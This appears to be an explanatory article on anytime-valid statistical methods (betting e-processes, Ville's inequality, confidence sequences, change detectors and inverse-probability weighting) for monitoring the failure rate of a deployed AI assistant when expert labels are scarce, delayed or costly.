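# Anytime-valid monitoring of AI failures when labels are scarce, delayed or costly

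## The monitoring problem and the statistics it needs

Anytime-valid monitoring is a family of statistical methods for tracking how often a deployed AI system fails. People check some of the system's outputs, and the methods turn their verdicts, as they arrive, into statements such as "the failure rate is below 3%". Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these methods keep the chance of ever making a false statement under a fixed limit, however often the operator looks at the results and whenever they decide to stop.

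The French mathematician Jean Ville published the central inequality in 1939. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) puts the age of the basic terms now used with it at roughly five years.

### Failures that set off no alarm

A server that runs out of memory triggers an alert within minutes, but a language model that starts giving worse answers stays online and keeps returning well-formed text. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such failures silent because no software error accompanies them. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 19 of 36 AI incidents with verifiable public sources triggered no monitoring alert; people found them through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure faults and 720 hours, or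 a month, for the five incidents in which the evaluation itself was broken. The sample is small, and because it leaves out silent failures that nobody has found, their true share is probably higher.

Someone, often an expert, has to read the outputs to find such failures. For example, a pharmacist can recognize a wrong answer about drug interactions that most users would miss. An output's *label* is the trusted verdict on it. The label determines the *loss*, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the output was. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else. The *risk* is the expected loss, which in that case is the failure rate.

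Labels can be scarce, delayed or costly, and the remedies differ. If 2% of outputs fail, 500 labels contain about ten failures, too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Delay is a separate problem. A lender learns whether a loan was a mistake when the borrower defaults, which can take years, and spending more on reviewers doesn't shorten the wait. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses medical images as an example of costly labels. A specialist has to mark up each scan, so it matters which scans are chosen. These problems can occur separately. A hospital with a large archive may have plenty of labels that are all old, while a company that screens chatbot replies for toxicity can get a label within the hour but has to pay for each one.

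Some labels never arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a problem in clinics, where a system's recommendation can change the treatment and therefore the outcome the hospital wanted to check the recommendation against.

Monitoring practice has not caught up. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found that nine included an evaluation in live production and 45 included no formal evaluation. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI and reported repeated calls for guidance on methods.

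### The running example

We use one invented example throughout, an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a week. Most of these conversations are easy and almost never go wrong, but one in ten is hard.

| Kind of conversation | Number per week | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.09% | 209 |

The operator doesn't know these rates. Experts can review 5% of the conversations, or 500 a week. The operator wants to show that the overall failure rate is below 3% and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong.

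Suppose for now that the experts label every conversation correctly and immediately, and that each new conversation has the same 2.09% chance of failing, regardless of what came before. Even under these favorable conditions, the obvious method does not work.

### What goes wrong with weekly looks

The obvious method is to compute an ordinary confidence interval every Monday from all the conversations so far and announce success once its upper end falls below 3%.

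Suppose the assistant is slightly worse and fails exactly 3% of the time, so any announcement that the rate is below 3% is false. The expected count after the first week is 300 failures. A one-sided 95% limit drops below 3% if the count is under about 272, which has a 5% chance. After the second week, the count must be under about 560 in 20,000 conversations, which again has a 5% chance. These two events overlap only partly, since the second count includes the first week's failures but adds new ones. With the usual normal approximation, both happen 2% of the time. The chance of a false announcement on at least one of the two Mondays is therefore 5 + 5 − 2 = 8%.

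Each further Monday adds a little more. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments, with a two-sided test at the 5% level on the accumulating data:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

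With no limit on the number of looks, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%. The interval narrows in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but the running average's fluctuations shrink slightly more slowly, so the average eventually falls outside the interval. Ramdas and Wang use an old name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

An operator who discards the old data and tests each week's batch alone does much worse. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python package, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the error rate of one test. This formula is correct for independent batches but overstates the chance for pooled data, where successive tests share most of their conversations. With independent weekly batches and an α of 5%, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 93%.

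Statisticians in many fields have seen repeated checks cause false positives. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, called ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" for website experiments that users monitor continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and checked the results after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid p-values kept the false positive rate under 5%.

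Pocock's correction uses a stricter level at each look. For ten looks, testing at 1.06% each time brings the overall error back to 5%. The method requires fixing the number of looks in advance, which suits a clinical trial because the trial ends. Monitoring a deployed assistant has no set end, and nobody knows beforehand which look will lead to a decision. Testing before release has the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who keeps testing until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure looks small enough. The results determine when testing stops, so the guarantee has to hold whenever that happens.

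### A fair game against the claim

The solution is to treat evidence as money won in a betting game. An operator who wants to reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is 3% or more bets imaginary money against it. The game is designed so that no betting strategy makes a profit on average if the hypothesis is true. If the operator wins a large amount anyway, that is good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

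Write θ for the limit, here 0.03, and Lₜ for the loss of conversation t. The operator starts with a wealth of 1. Before each conversation the operator chooses a bet λₜ, and once the label is in, the wealth changes according to

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(θ − Lₜ)).

A good conversation (loss 0) multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.03λₜ, a small gain, and a failure (loss 1) multiplies it by 1 − 0.97λₜ, a large loss. The bet λₜ must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − θ), about 1.03, because a higher bet could make the wealth negative. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this construction for any quantity between 0 and 1 in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, and Xu and colleagues use it in the form given here.

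Over four rounds, the operator bets 0.313 three times (the reason for that figure comes later), then gets nervous after a failure and lowers the bet to 0.2.

| Round | Bet | Outcome | Factor | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | good | 1.0094 | 1.0094 |
| 2 | 0.313 | good | 1.0094 | 1.0189 |
| 3 | 0.313 | failure | 0.6967 | 0.7098 |
| 4 | 0.2 | good | 1.0060 | 0.7141 |

One failure reduces the wealth by 30%, and at the original bet it takes 39 good conversations to win that back. If the failure rate is exactly 3%, the game is fair, because the expected factor in each of the first three rounds is 0.97 × 1.0094 + 0.03 × 0.6967 = 1. In general, the expected factor is 1 + λₜ(θ − risk). At a risk of 3% this is 1 for every bet. At a higher risk it is 1 or less, so under the hypothesis the operator can never expect a gain. A process whose expected next value, given everything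 known so far, never exceeds its present value is a *supermartingale*. If the two are always equal, it is also a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game.

Changing the bet in round 4 did not affect fairness, because the change depended only on labels the operator had already seen. A choice is *predictable* if it depends only on information available before the current label is revealed. A bettor may use any strategy as long as each choice is predictable.

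The claim concerns all conversations, so the operator must set each bet before seeing the conversation. Suppose hard conversations fail 29.1% of the time, which brings the overall failure rate to exactly 3%. An operator who looks at each conversation first, bets 0.313 on the easy ones and bets nothing on the hard ones will win nearly every bet. The wealth passes 20 after about 370 conversations on average, and the operator reaches a false conclusion. Xu and colleagues prevent this by letting each bet depend only on earlier cases.

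### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality gives the wealth threshold. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

To prove this, suppose an operator plays until the wealth first reaches 20 and bets nothing afterwards. This strategy is allowed because zero is an allowed bet and the decision to stop uses only the past. The expected wealth at any later date n is therefore still at most 1. If the chance of having reached 20 by date n were greater than 1/20, the runs that reached 20 would contribute more than 20 × 1/20 = 1 to the expected wealth. The other runs could not offset this, because wealth is never negative, so the expected wealth would exceed 1, a contradiction. The chance is therefore at most 1/20 for every n, and so for the whole future.

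The number of looks doesn't appear in the guarantee because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20. The operator may check after every conversation, every Monday or only after a press inquiry, and checking more often can't raise that probability.

Such a record of evidence is called an *e-process*. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far. The betting wealth above is an e-process for the hypothesis "the risk is at least 3%", and when it reaches 20 the operator may announce that the risk is lower. Ramdas and Wang also show that one team can take over another's e-process and continue from its current wealth, even if they chose to do so because the results looked promising, which would not be valid with p-values.

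The threshold of 20 is only slightly conservative in this example. One good conversation adds less than 1% to the wealth, so the wealth can't be far above 20 when it first crosses. If the failure rate is exactly 3% and the bet stays at 0.313, the chance of ever crossing is between 4.95% and 5%. Over a short horizon the chance is further below 5%, because many runs that would eventually cross have not had time to. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap, which could in principle let an operator with a firm end date use a lower threshold.

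### How much to bet

Validity holds for any predictable bets. Speed depends on choosing them well.

Maximising the expected wealth is a poor way to choose the bet, because it leads to a bet that loses everything at the first failure. At the true failure rate of 2.09%, each round multiplies the expected wealth by 1 + 0.0091λ, which is largest at the largest bet, λ = 1.03. With that bet, the operator would need 99 good conversations in a row from the start to reach a wealth of 20, and the chance of such a run is about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the wealth drops to zero before reaching 20 and stays there.

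Since wealth multiplies from round to round, the sensible target is its logarithm, which adds up. The expected increase per case in the logarithm of the e-process is its *growth rate*. In the example it equals

0.9791 × ln(1 + 0.03λ) + 0.0209 × ln(1 − 0.97λ).

For losses of 0 or 1, setting the derivative to zero gives a best bet of (θ − r)/(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the limit and r is the true failure rate. Here that is 0.0091/0.0291, or 0.313. The best bet shrinks as the true rate rises toward the limit, and it is zero if the rate is at or above the limit.

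| Bet | Factor after a good conversation | Factor after a failure | Growth rate | Average number of cases to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 1.0047 | 0.848 | 0.00114 | about 2,620 |
| 0.313 | 1.0094 | 0.697 | 0.00159 | about 1,890 |
| 0.625 | 1.0188 | 0.393 | −0.00130 | wealth shrinks in the long run |
| 1.031 | 1.0309 | 0 | minus infinity | ruin at the first failure |

The last column is ln 20, or 3.00, divided by the growth rate. Betting too little does less harm than betting too much. With half the best bet, the operator needs about 700 more labels. With double the best bet, the operator's wealth shrinks over time, even though the operator is right about the assistant.

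With the best bet, the operator reaches a conclusion after an average of less than a fifth of one week's conversations, if the experts label all of them. The number needed varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 1,450 conversations. A conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 3,200 conversations to have a 95% chance of succeeding at this failure rate. The betting operator usually finishes earlier, but takes longer in roughly one run in seven.

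A test that allows peeking can need less data on average than a fixed-size test, though people often assume it needs much more. A comparison in Ramdas and Wang tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed-size test with 5% errors in both directions needs 280 tosses. Wald's sequential test, which multiplies the evidence toss by toss much as the betting game does, needed an average of about 139 tosses in 10,000 simulations when the coin was biased, and about 138 when it was fair. Both examples favor the sequential method somewhat, because the bettor knows the alternative exactly.

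In practice, the operator does not know r. The operator can estimate it from the earlier labels and put the estimate into the formula, which keeps the bet predictable. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a default of this kind, with bets that are larger when the losses so far have varied little, shrink slowly as cases accumulate, and are capped at half or three quarters of the maximum to prevent ruin. Alternatively, the operator can spread the initial money over many bets and add up the winnings, since a mixture of fair games is itself fair. Li and colleagues do this in their test for unseen kinds of failure, averaging over every bet between 0 and 1. A poor estimate of r or a poorly chosen mixture delays the conclusion, but the probability of a false conclusion still can't exceed 5%.

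The operator loses nothing by using only this type of game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that, for quantities between 0 and 1, every fair game against the hypothesis "the mean is exactly m" has this product form with some sequence of predictable bets, so the operator can improve the game only by choosing better bets.

### From one test to an interval

So far the operator has a yes-or-no answer about 3%. A manager will want an estimate of the failure rate itself, with a margin of error.

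We can get an interval for the failure rate by playing many games at once. For each candidate value m between 0 and 1, we open a separate account with 1 unit of money and bet against the claim that the failure rate is m. We rule out every candidate whose account has reached 20. The candidates that remain at any moment form the interval for that moment. The sequence of these intervals over time is a *confidence sequence*, meaning that with probability at least 95%, every interval in it contains the true failure rate.

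Running thousands of tests at once does not inflate the error the way peeking does, so no correction for their number is necessary. The interval misses the truth only if the operator strikes out the true value of m, which requires the account for that value to reach 20. The game in that account is fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whatever happens in the other accounts.

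Suppose that exactly 209 of the 10,000 conversations in the example's first week failed. The operator had guessed a failure rate of 2.09% beforehand and set the bet in each game by the formula above, with m in place of θ.

| Candidate failure rate | Wealth after one week | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 8.5 | stays |
| 2.5% | 38 | out |
| 3.0% | about 7.9 million | out |

The upper end of the interval is 2.46%. An ordinary one-sided limit from the same data would be 2.33%, which is 0.13 percentage points lower because it doesn't have to stay valid whenever the operator looks. The interval here relies on a lucky guess of the rate, and an operator who has to learn the rate along the way gets a somewhat wider one.

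The operator may also not know whether the true value is above or below a given candidate m. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas hedge by betting half of the money in each account that the true value is higher than m and half that it is lower. Either half must then grow fortyfold to bring the account to 20 by itself, which in the example would raise the upper limit from 2.46% to 2.50%. In their simulations, the hedged intervals did about as well as older methods when the data varied as much as possible, and much better when the variance was low and the distribution lopsided. Failure data resemble the second case because they are nearly all 0s, with an occasional 1. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) ranks these intervals among the tightest known for sequential estimation of a bounded mean, though Ramdas is an author of both papers.

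The assumptions are weak. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, so a partial failure can have a loss of, say, 0.4. Each new loss must have the same expected value given the past. The losses need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas even let an opponent choose a new distribution for every case after seeing the bet, as long as the mean stays the same.

Because all the intervals contain the true value with 95% probability, the operator can permanently rule out a candidate value once its account reaches 20, even if the account later falls. The interval therefore never widens. This assumes that the true value doesn't change. If the assistant's failure rate rises from 2% to 4% in the tenth week, the operator may have ruled out 4% long before.

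## What a monitor can promise

Suppose the operator correctly announces that the assistant fails less than 3% of the time. If an update then raises the rate to 4%, the announcement becomes false. When the failure rate can change, monitoring can be used to support several different claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

### Certificates, alarms and changes

A *certificate* is the claim that the risk is below a limit. Its null hypothesis is that the risk is at or above the limit, so the chance of calling a bad system good is at most 5%. An *alarm* is the claim that the risk is above the limit. Its null hypothesis is that the risk has been at or below the limit all along, so the chance of calling a good system bad is at most 5%. A *change detector* needs no limit. The null hypothesis in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha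 and Ramdas, 2026) is that all observations come independently from one unspecified distribution.

The table shows when each statement would be true of the assistant.

| Failure rate | "The rate is below 3%" | "The rate is above 3%" | "Something has changed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09% throughout | true | false | false |
| 5% throughout | false | true | false |
| 1%, later 2% | true | false | true after the rise |
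| 2%, later 5% | true, then false | true after the rise | true after the rise |

An assistant that has been bad since launch gives a change detector nothing to find.

To raise an alarm, the operator plays the betting game in reverse:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Lₜ − θ)).

Now each failure increases the wealth and each good conversation reduces it. The bet must lie between 0 and 1/θ. If the true rate is 5%, the best bet against a 3% limit is 0.687. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 1.67, each good conversation reduces it by 2%, and the wealth reaches 20 after 500 to 600 labels on average.

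The operator can play both games at once. As long as the rate is constant and not exactly 3%, only one of the two possible announcements is false, so the chance of a false one is still at most 5%. But both games may stay undecided for a long time. At a true rate of 2.9%, the certificate takes about 170,000 labels on average, or more than six years at 500 a week. The operator can't treat the absence of an alarm during those years as a certificate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the 5% limit on false alarms.

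Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, point out that a certificate extends to future cases only if the data distribution stays fixed. If the risk can vary, winning the certificate game refutes only the hypothesis that the risk was at or above the limit in every round. The risk may have been below the limit last spring and above it ever since. An alarm needs no assumption about the future because it concerns only what has already happened.

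### The average so far and the risk now

When the risk varies, a monitor can track two quantities. The *current risk* is the expected loss of the case at hand, given the past. The *running risk* is the average of this expected loss over all cases so far.

Suppose the assistant fails 2.09% of the time for 40 weeks and then 6% of the time. The running risk is 2.45% four weeks after the rise and 2.99% after 12 weeks, and it passes 3% only in the 13th week. In the first 12 weeks after the rise, about 7,200 conversations fail, compared with about 2,500 at the old rate. These running risks are true averages, so even an operator with every label and no sampling error would see this measure stay below 3% for 12 weeks.

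In general, if the failure rate is r₀ for n cases and then rises to r₁, the average over all cases stays at or below the threshold θ for another n(θ − r₀)/(r₁ − θ) cases, and the rise stays hidden for that long. If the good period had lasted two years instead of 40 weeks, the same rise would stay hidden for 31 weeks.

The running risk can also overstate the current risk. If the assistant fails 6% of the time in its first four weeks and 2.09% after a repair, the running risk remains above 3% for 13 weeks after the repair. The running risk is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as checking compliance with a contract that limits total failures over a year. But the current risk is what matters when deciding whether to switch the assistant off today.

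### Supervised risk monitoring

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents the benchmark method for when labels are plentiful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this method supervised risk monitoring and extends it to streams where an automatic judge supplies most of the labels.

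The method compares the deployed system with its own earlier performance. Before release, the operator labels a sample of test cases and computes an upper bound U on the original risk. An ordinary confidence bound is enough here because the operator computes it only once. After release, the operator keeps updating a lower bound on the running risk. This bound must hold at all times simultaneously. The operator raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds U plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance.

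Each bound can be wrong. Let δ_S be the chance that U is below the original risk, and δ_T the chance that the lower bound ever exceeds the running risk. Suppose that the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are right. Then

lower bound ≤ running risk ≤ original risk + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance,

and no alarm can occur. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound, and the chance of that is at most δ_S + δ_T. With 2.5% for each, the total is 5%. Adding the two is valid however the errors depend on each other, and it wastes very little: if they were independent, the exact figure would be 4.94%.

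The two errors have different consequences, though. The operator computes U only once, so if U is too low, the alarm line stays too low for as long as the system runs.

In the example, suppose the operator labeled 10,000 test conversations before release and found 209 failures. An exact binomial bound gives a U of about 2.4%, and adding a tolerance of 0.6 percentage points puts the alarm line at 3.0%. The highest risk the operator meant to tolerate was 2.09% + 0.6%, or 2.69%. A running risk that settles between 2.69% and 3.0% violates the null hypothesis, but the method will probably never detect it. With only 1,000 test conversations and 21 failures, the alarm line would be at about 3.8%.

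The line also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, would put it at 4.05% even with 10,000 conversations. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds that adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer cases.

The betting interval from the previous section assumes a constant mean, so it can't supply the lower bound when the risk drifts. An *empirical-Bernstein* bound replaces it, which adapts to the observed variance and follows an average that changes over time. The cases must be independent, but each may come from a different distribution. An operator who prefers a fixed limit to a comparison with the past can drop U and use the whole 5% for the lower bound.

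Researchers tried the method on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. They fed the network images with various distortions and tested for a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways did consistent harm, though it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. So an operator can't reliably judge from how the inputs look whether a change will hurt.

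### Testing the current risk

Timans and colleagues use the reversed betting game above to test a stricter null hypothesis, that the current risk is at or below the limit at *every* step. Under this hypothesis, no round has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the cases are dependent and the distribution shifts in any way.

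If the current risk never exceeds the limit, the running risk can't either. An alarm about the running risk is therefore also valid for the current risk, but it may come much later. The reverse does not hold. In the example, an alarm in the second week after the rise to 6% would be correct about the current risk, but the running risk was still well under 3%.

Past rounds still affect a monitor that tests the current risk, because its wealth is a product over all rounds and a bettor who keeps betting on failures loses wealth while the system is good. The best fixed bet against a failure rate of 6% is 1.03, which doubles the wealth after a failure and reduces it by 3% after a good conversation. With this bet, after 40 weeks at 2.09%, the operator would need about 54 weeks at 6% to get back to a wealth of 1, far longer than the 12 weeks for which the running risk hid the problem. Timans and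 colleagues acknowledge this effect in their approximate worst-case delay, which grows with the length of the good period before the change.

To remedy this, they adapt the bet. They estimate the failure rate from past losses and bet nothing while the estimate is below the limit, which protects the wealth. If the estimate uses the whole history, it is the observed running average, so in the example there would be little or no betting for about 12 weeks. They therefore also use a sliding window of recent cases. With a window of the last 1,000 labels, at 500 a week, the average would typically pass 3% within about half a week of the rise. The guarantee holds as long as the window affects only the bet, because the bet is still predictable. Deleting old losses from the wealth amounts to starting a new test, with its own chance of a false alarm.

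One experiment mixed pictures of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs and raised the house numbers' share by five percentage points every 200 steps. Among the methods that kept their false-alarm guarantee, the betting method had the shortest detection delays. Comparing the raw running average with the limit gave too many false alarms, but this isn't evidence against supervised risk monitoring, which puts a confidence bound around the average before making any comparison.

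### Harmful and harmless changes in the inputs

In the running example, a monitor that watches only the inputs and raises an alarm when they change could give a false alarm or miss a real increase in failures. Its advantage is that inputs are free, while labels are expensive.

| What happens | Share of hard conversations | Failure rate on hard ones | Overall failure rate | Do the inputs change? |
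|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 2.09% | no |
| Users ask fewer hard questions | 5% | 20% | 1.10% | yes |
| Users ask more hard questions | 20% | 20% | 4.08% | yes |
| The assistant gets worse at hard questions | 10% | 40% | 4.09% | no |

An input monitor would raise an alarm in the second row, where the failure rate has halved, but not in the fourth, where it has doubled. It can detect a change in what users ask, which may be worth knowing, but it can't show whether more answers are wrong.

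*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the model still does well, because it saw many young adults in training and their risk is easier to predict. A much older population would be a harmful change in the inputs. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would change how the inputs relate to sepsis risk without changing the inputs themselves, which researchers call *concept shift*.

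WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, builds on *conformal test martingales*. A monitor of this kind scores each new case by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label, then ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If the order of the cases carries no information, every rank is equally likely, and the monitor bets against that. It uses labels, but it still tests for change rather than harm. On a dataset of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that made the model's prediction intervals *more* reliable, and the standard monitor raised an alarm anyway. WATCH, which reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new inputs, raised none. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the second does not, the likely cause is concept shift.

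WATCH tests the null hypothesis that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and that the estimated weights correctly describe the new inputs. It still does not test whether the risk is above a limit. In the third row of the table, both parts of the null hypothesis could be true, so WATCH would probably raise no alarm while the failure rate doubled. This can be reasonable for a model that gives prediction intervals, because the method widens them where necessary, but an assistant that just answers questions gives no intervals to widen.

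Two studies disagree on how well conformal martingales detect harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that they couldn't detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, and that they responded similarly to slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. Prinster and colleagues found that they detected concept shift over three times as fast as supervised risk monitoring, with an average delay of 116 cases against 537 on the medical spending data. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the setups. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations of sharp shifts, the martingales had at most 100 ordinary cases before the change, while Prinster and colleagues used a large calibration set. Conformal martingales seem well suited to detecting sudden changes in a system with a long, trusted record, but poorly suited to monitoring a system that may have been bad from the start.

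Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their original theorem, which was false without an extra condition on how each case depends on the order of earlier ones. The setting they use in practice satisfies the condition, so their experimental results stand.

### Two promises about false alarms

The guarantees so far bound the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Work on change detection more often uses the *average run length*, the expected number of cases until an alarm when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) applies a detector with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, about 12 regular seasons, to the game scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. The detector picked up the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

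A monitor with a long average run length can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that raises an alarm with probability 1/γ at every step, independently of the past, so its average run length is exactly γ. A lifetime bound is much stronger, because a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm makes the average run length infinite.

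An operator can turn a test with a lifetime bound into a change detector by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average run length is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the error rate of each test. An error rate of 5% is too high for this use, because it guarantees an average of only 20 labels between false alarms. An operator who reviews 500 conversations a week and wants an average of ten years between false alarms needs a run length of 260,000 labels, so each test must reach a wealth of 260,000 instead of 20 before it rejects.

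Here is what the two promises mean for an assistant that stays good.

| Time in operation | Chance of a false alarm with a 5% lifetime bound | Chance with an average of ten years to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | at most 5% | about 10% |
| 5 years | at most 5% | about 39% |
| 10 years | at most 5% | about 63% |
| 30 years | at most 5% | about 95% |

The last column assumes that the time to a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that this is approximately true for common detectors with high thresholds. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses the same conversion for heart patients. If a false alarm takes 180 measurements on average, the chance of one within the first 60 is 28%.

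An average of ten years before a false alarm does not make early false alarms unlikely. A detector that raises a false alarm immediately in half of all deployments and after 20 years in the other half has the same average. An operator therefore also needs a bound on the chance of an early false alarm. Saha and Ramdas prove that, for their detectors with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. In the example, this chance is at most 10% in the first year.

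The difference is larger for an operator with many systems. If 100 good assistants each have a monitor with a 5% lifetime bound on false alarms, the operator can expect at most five of the monitors ever to raise one. If each monitor instead averages ten years between false alarms and restarts after every alarm, the operator can expect about ten false alarms a year.

The lifetime bound slows detection of late changes. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, get such a bound by giving each new test a smaller share of the total error allowance, α. The test that starts at case n gets 6α/(π²n²), and these shares add up to α. With α at 5%, a test that starts after ten years and 260,000 labels has an error allowance of about one in two trillion, so its wealth must reach about two trillion, rather than 20, to raise an alarm. Because wealth grows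 exponentially, this takes only about nine times as many labels, but the requirement keeps rising with the age of the monitor.

A stream that has had the same failure rate since its first case contains no change, so a detector of arbitrary changes with a 5% lifetime bound on false alarms must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on it. Saha and Ramdas show that the detector therefore has some chance of never detecting a real change to that rate, which makes its average delay infinite. Testing against a fixed limit avoids this problem. Timans and colleagues show that their test is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the risk goes above the limit and stays there.

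Prinster and colleagues measured delays under both promises. On the medical spending data, under a 1% lifetime bound, WATCH took 116 cases and supervised risk monitoring took 537. The gap narrowed to 102 against 111 when both were set to an average run length of 20,000. Simpler methods may offer neither promise. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

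Few monitors run undisturbed for ten years. The lifetime bound covers one test up to its first alarm, so an operator who starts a new test with every release takes on a new false-alarm risk of up to 5% each time. With monthly releases and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator would have to divide it among the releases in advance, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each one after that.

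## Reviewing a random sample with known probabilities

In the running example, the experts can read 500 of each week's 10,000 conversations. If the operator sends them only conversations that users complained about or that a filter flagged, they will find many failures, which helps engineers fix them. But the operator can't work out the overall failure rate from the results.

### Reviewing only suspicious cases

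Suppose the experts read only hard conversations. About 20% of these fail, more than nine times the overall rate of 2.09%, so an operator who treats them as typical will raise a false alarm. Since only one conversation in ten is hard, failures on hard conversations make up 2% of all conversations. An operator who makes this correction still knows nothing about the easy conversations, because the experts read none of them. If these begin to fail 5% of the time, the overall rate rises to 6.5% and the experts' verdicts look the same.

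Reading more hard conversations doesn't help. Cao (2026) proved in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that reviewers who read every case inside some region and none outside it can identify a risk above the limit only if the failures inside the region, as a share of all cases, exceed the limit on their own. Suppose a second system has the same failures inside the region and none outside. If the inside failures are within the limit, the second system is acceptable, but it produces exactly the same inputs and verdicts as the real one, so any alarm is equally likely to go off for either system. If the inside failures exceed the limit, no acceptable system could produce them at that rate, and enough labels will show that the risk is above the limit.

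In the example, an alarm at 3% is justified only if hard conversations fail more than 30% of the time. A certificate is even harder to justify, because the operator has to allow for the possibility that every conversation outside the region fails. The region would therefore have to cover more than 97% of all conversations.

Another problem is that complaints depend on what users notice. They could double because the assistant became worse or because the company made the complaint button bigger.

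### Weighting each label by its review probability

The remedy is to give every conversation some chance of review, record that chance and correct for it. Suppose a computer randomly sends 2% of the easy conversations and 32% of the hard ones to the experts.

| Kind of conversation | Number per week | Expected reviews | Expected failures found | Each counts as | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
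| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 0.18 | 50 | 9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 320 | 64 | 3.125 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 64.18 | – | 209 |

The plain average of the 500 labels would be 12.8%. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each reviewed loss by its review probability. The experts review a hard conversation with probability 0.32, so a failure on one counts as 1/0.32, or 3.125. The weighted failures add up to 209 on average, which gives the correct rate of 2.09%.

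The proof is short. Let qₜ be the review probability of conversation t. It may depend on the conversation and on all earlier labels. Let Rₜ be 1 if the experts review the conversation and 0 if they don't, so the weighted loss is RₜLₜ/qₜ. Now hold the past, the conversation and its loss fixed. Only the draw is left to chance, and the expected weighted loss is

qₜ × (Lₜ/qₜ) + (1 − qₜ) × 0 = Lₜ.

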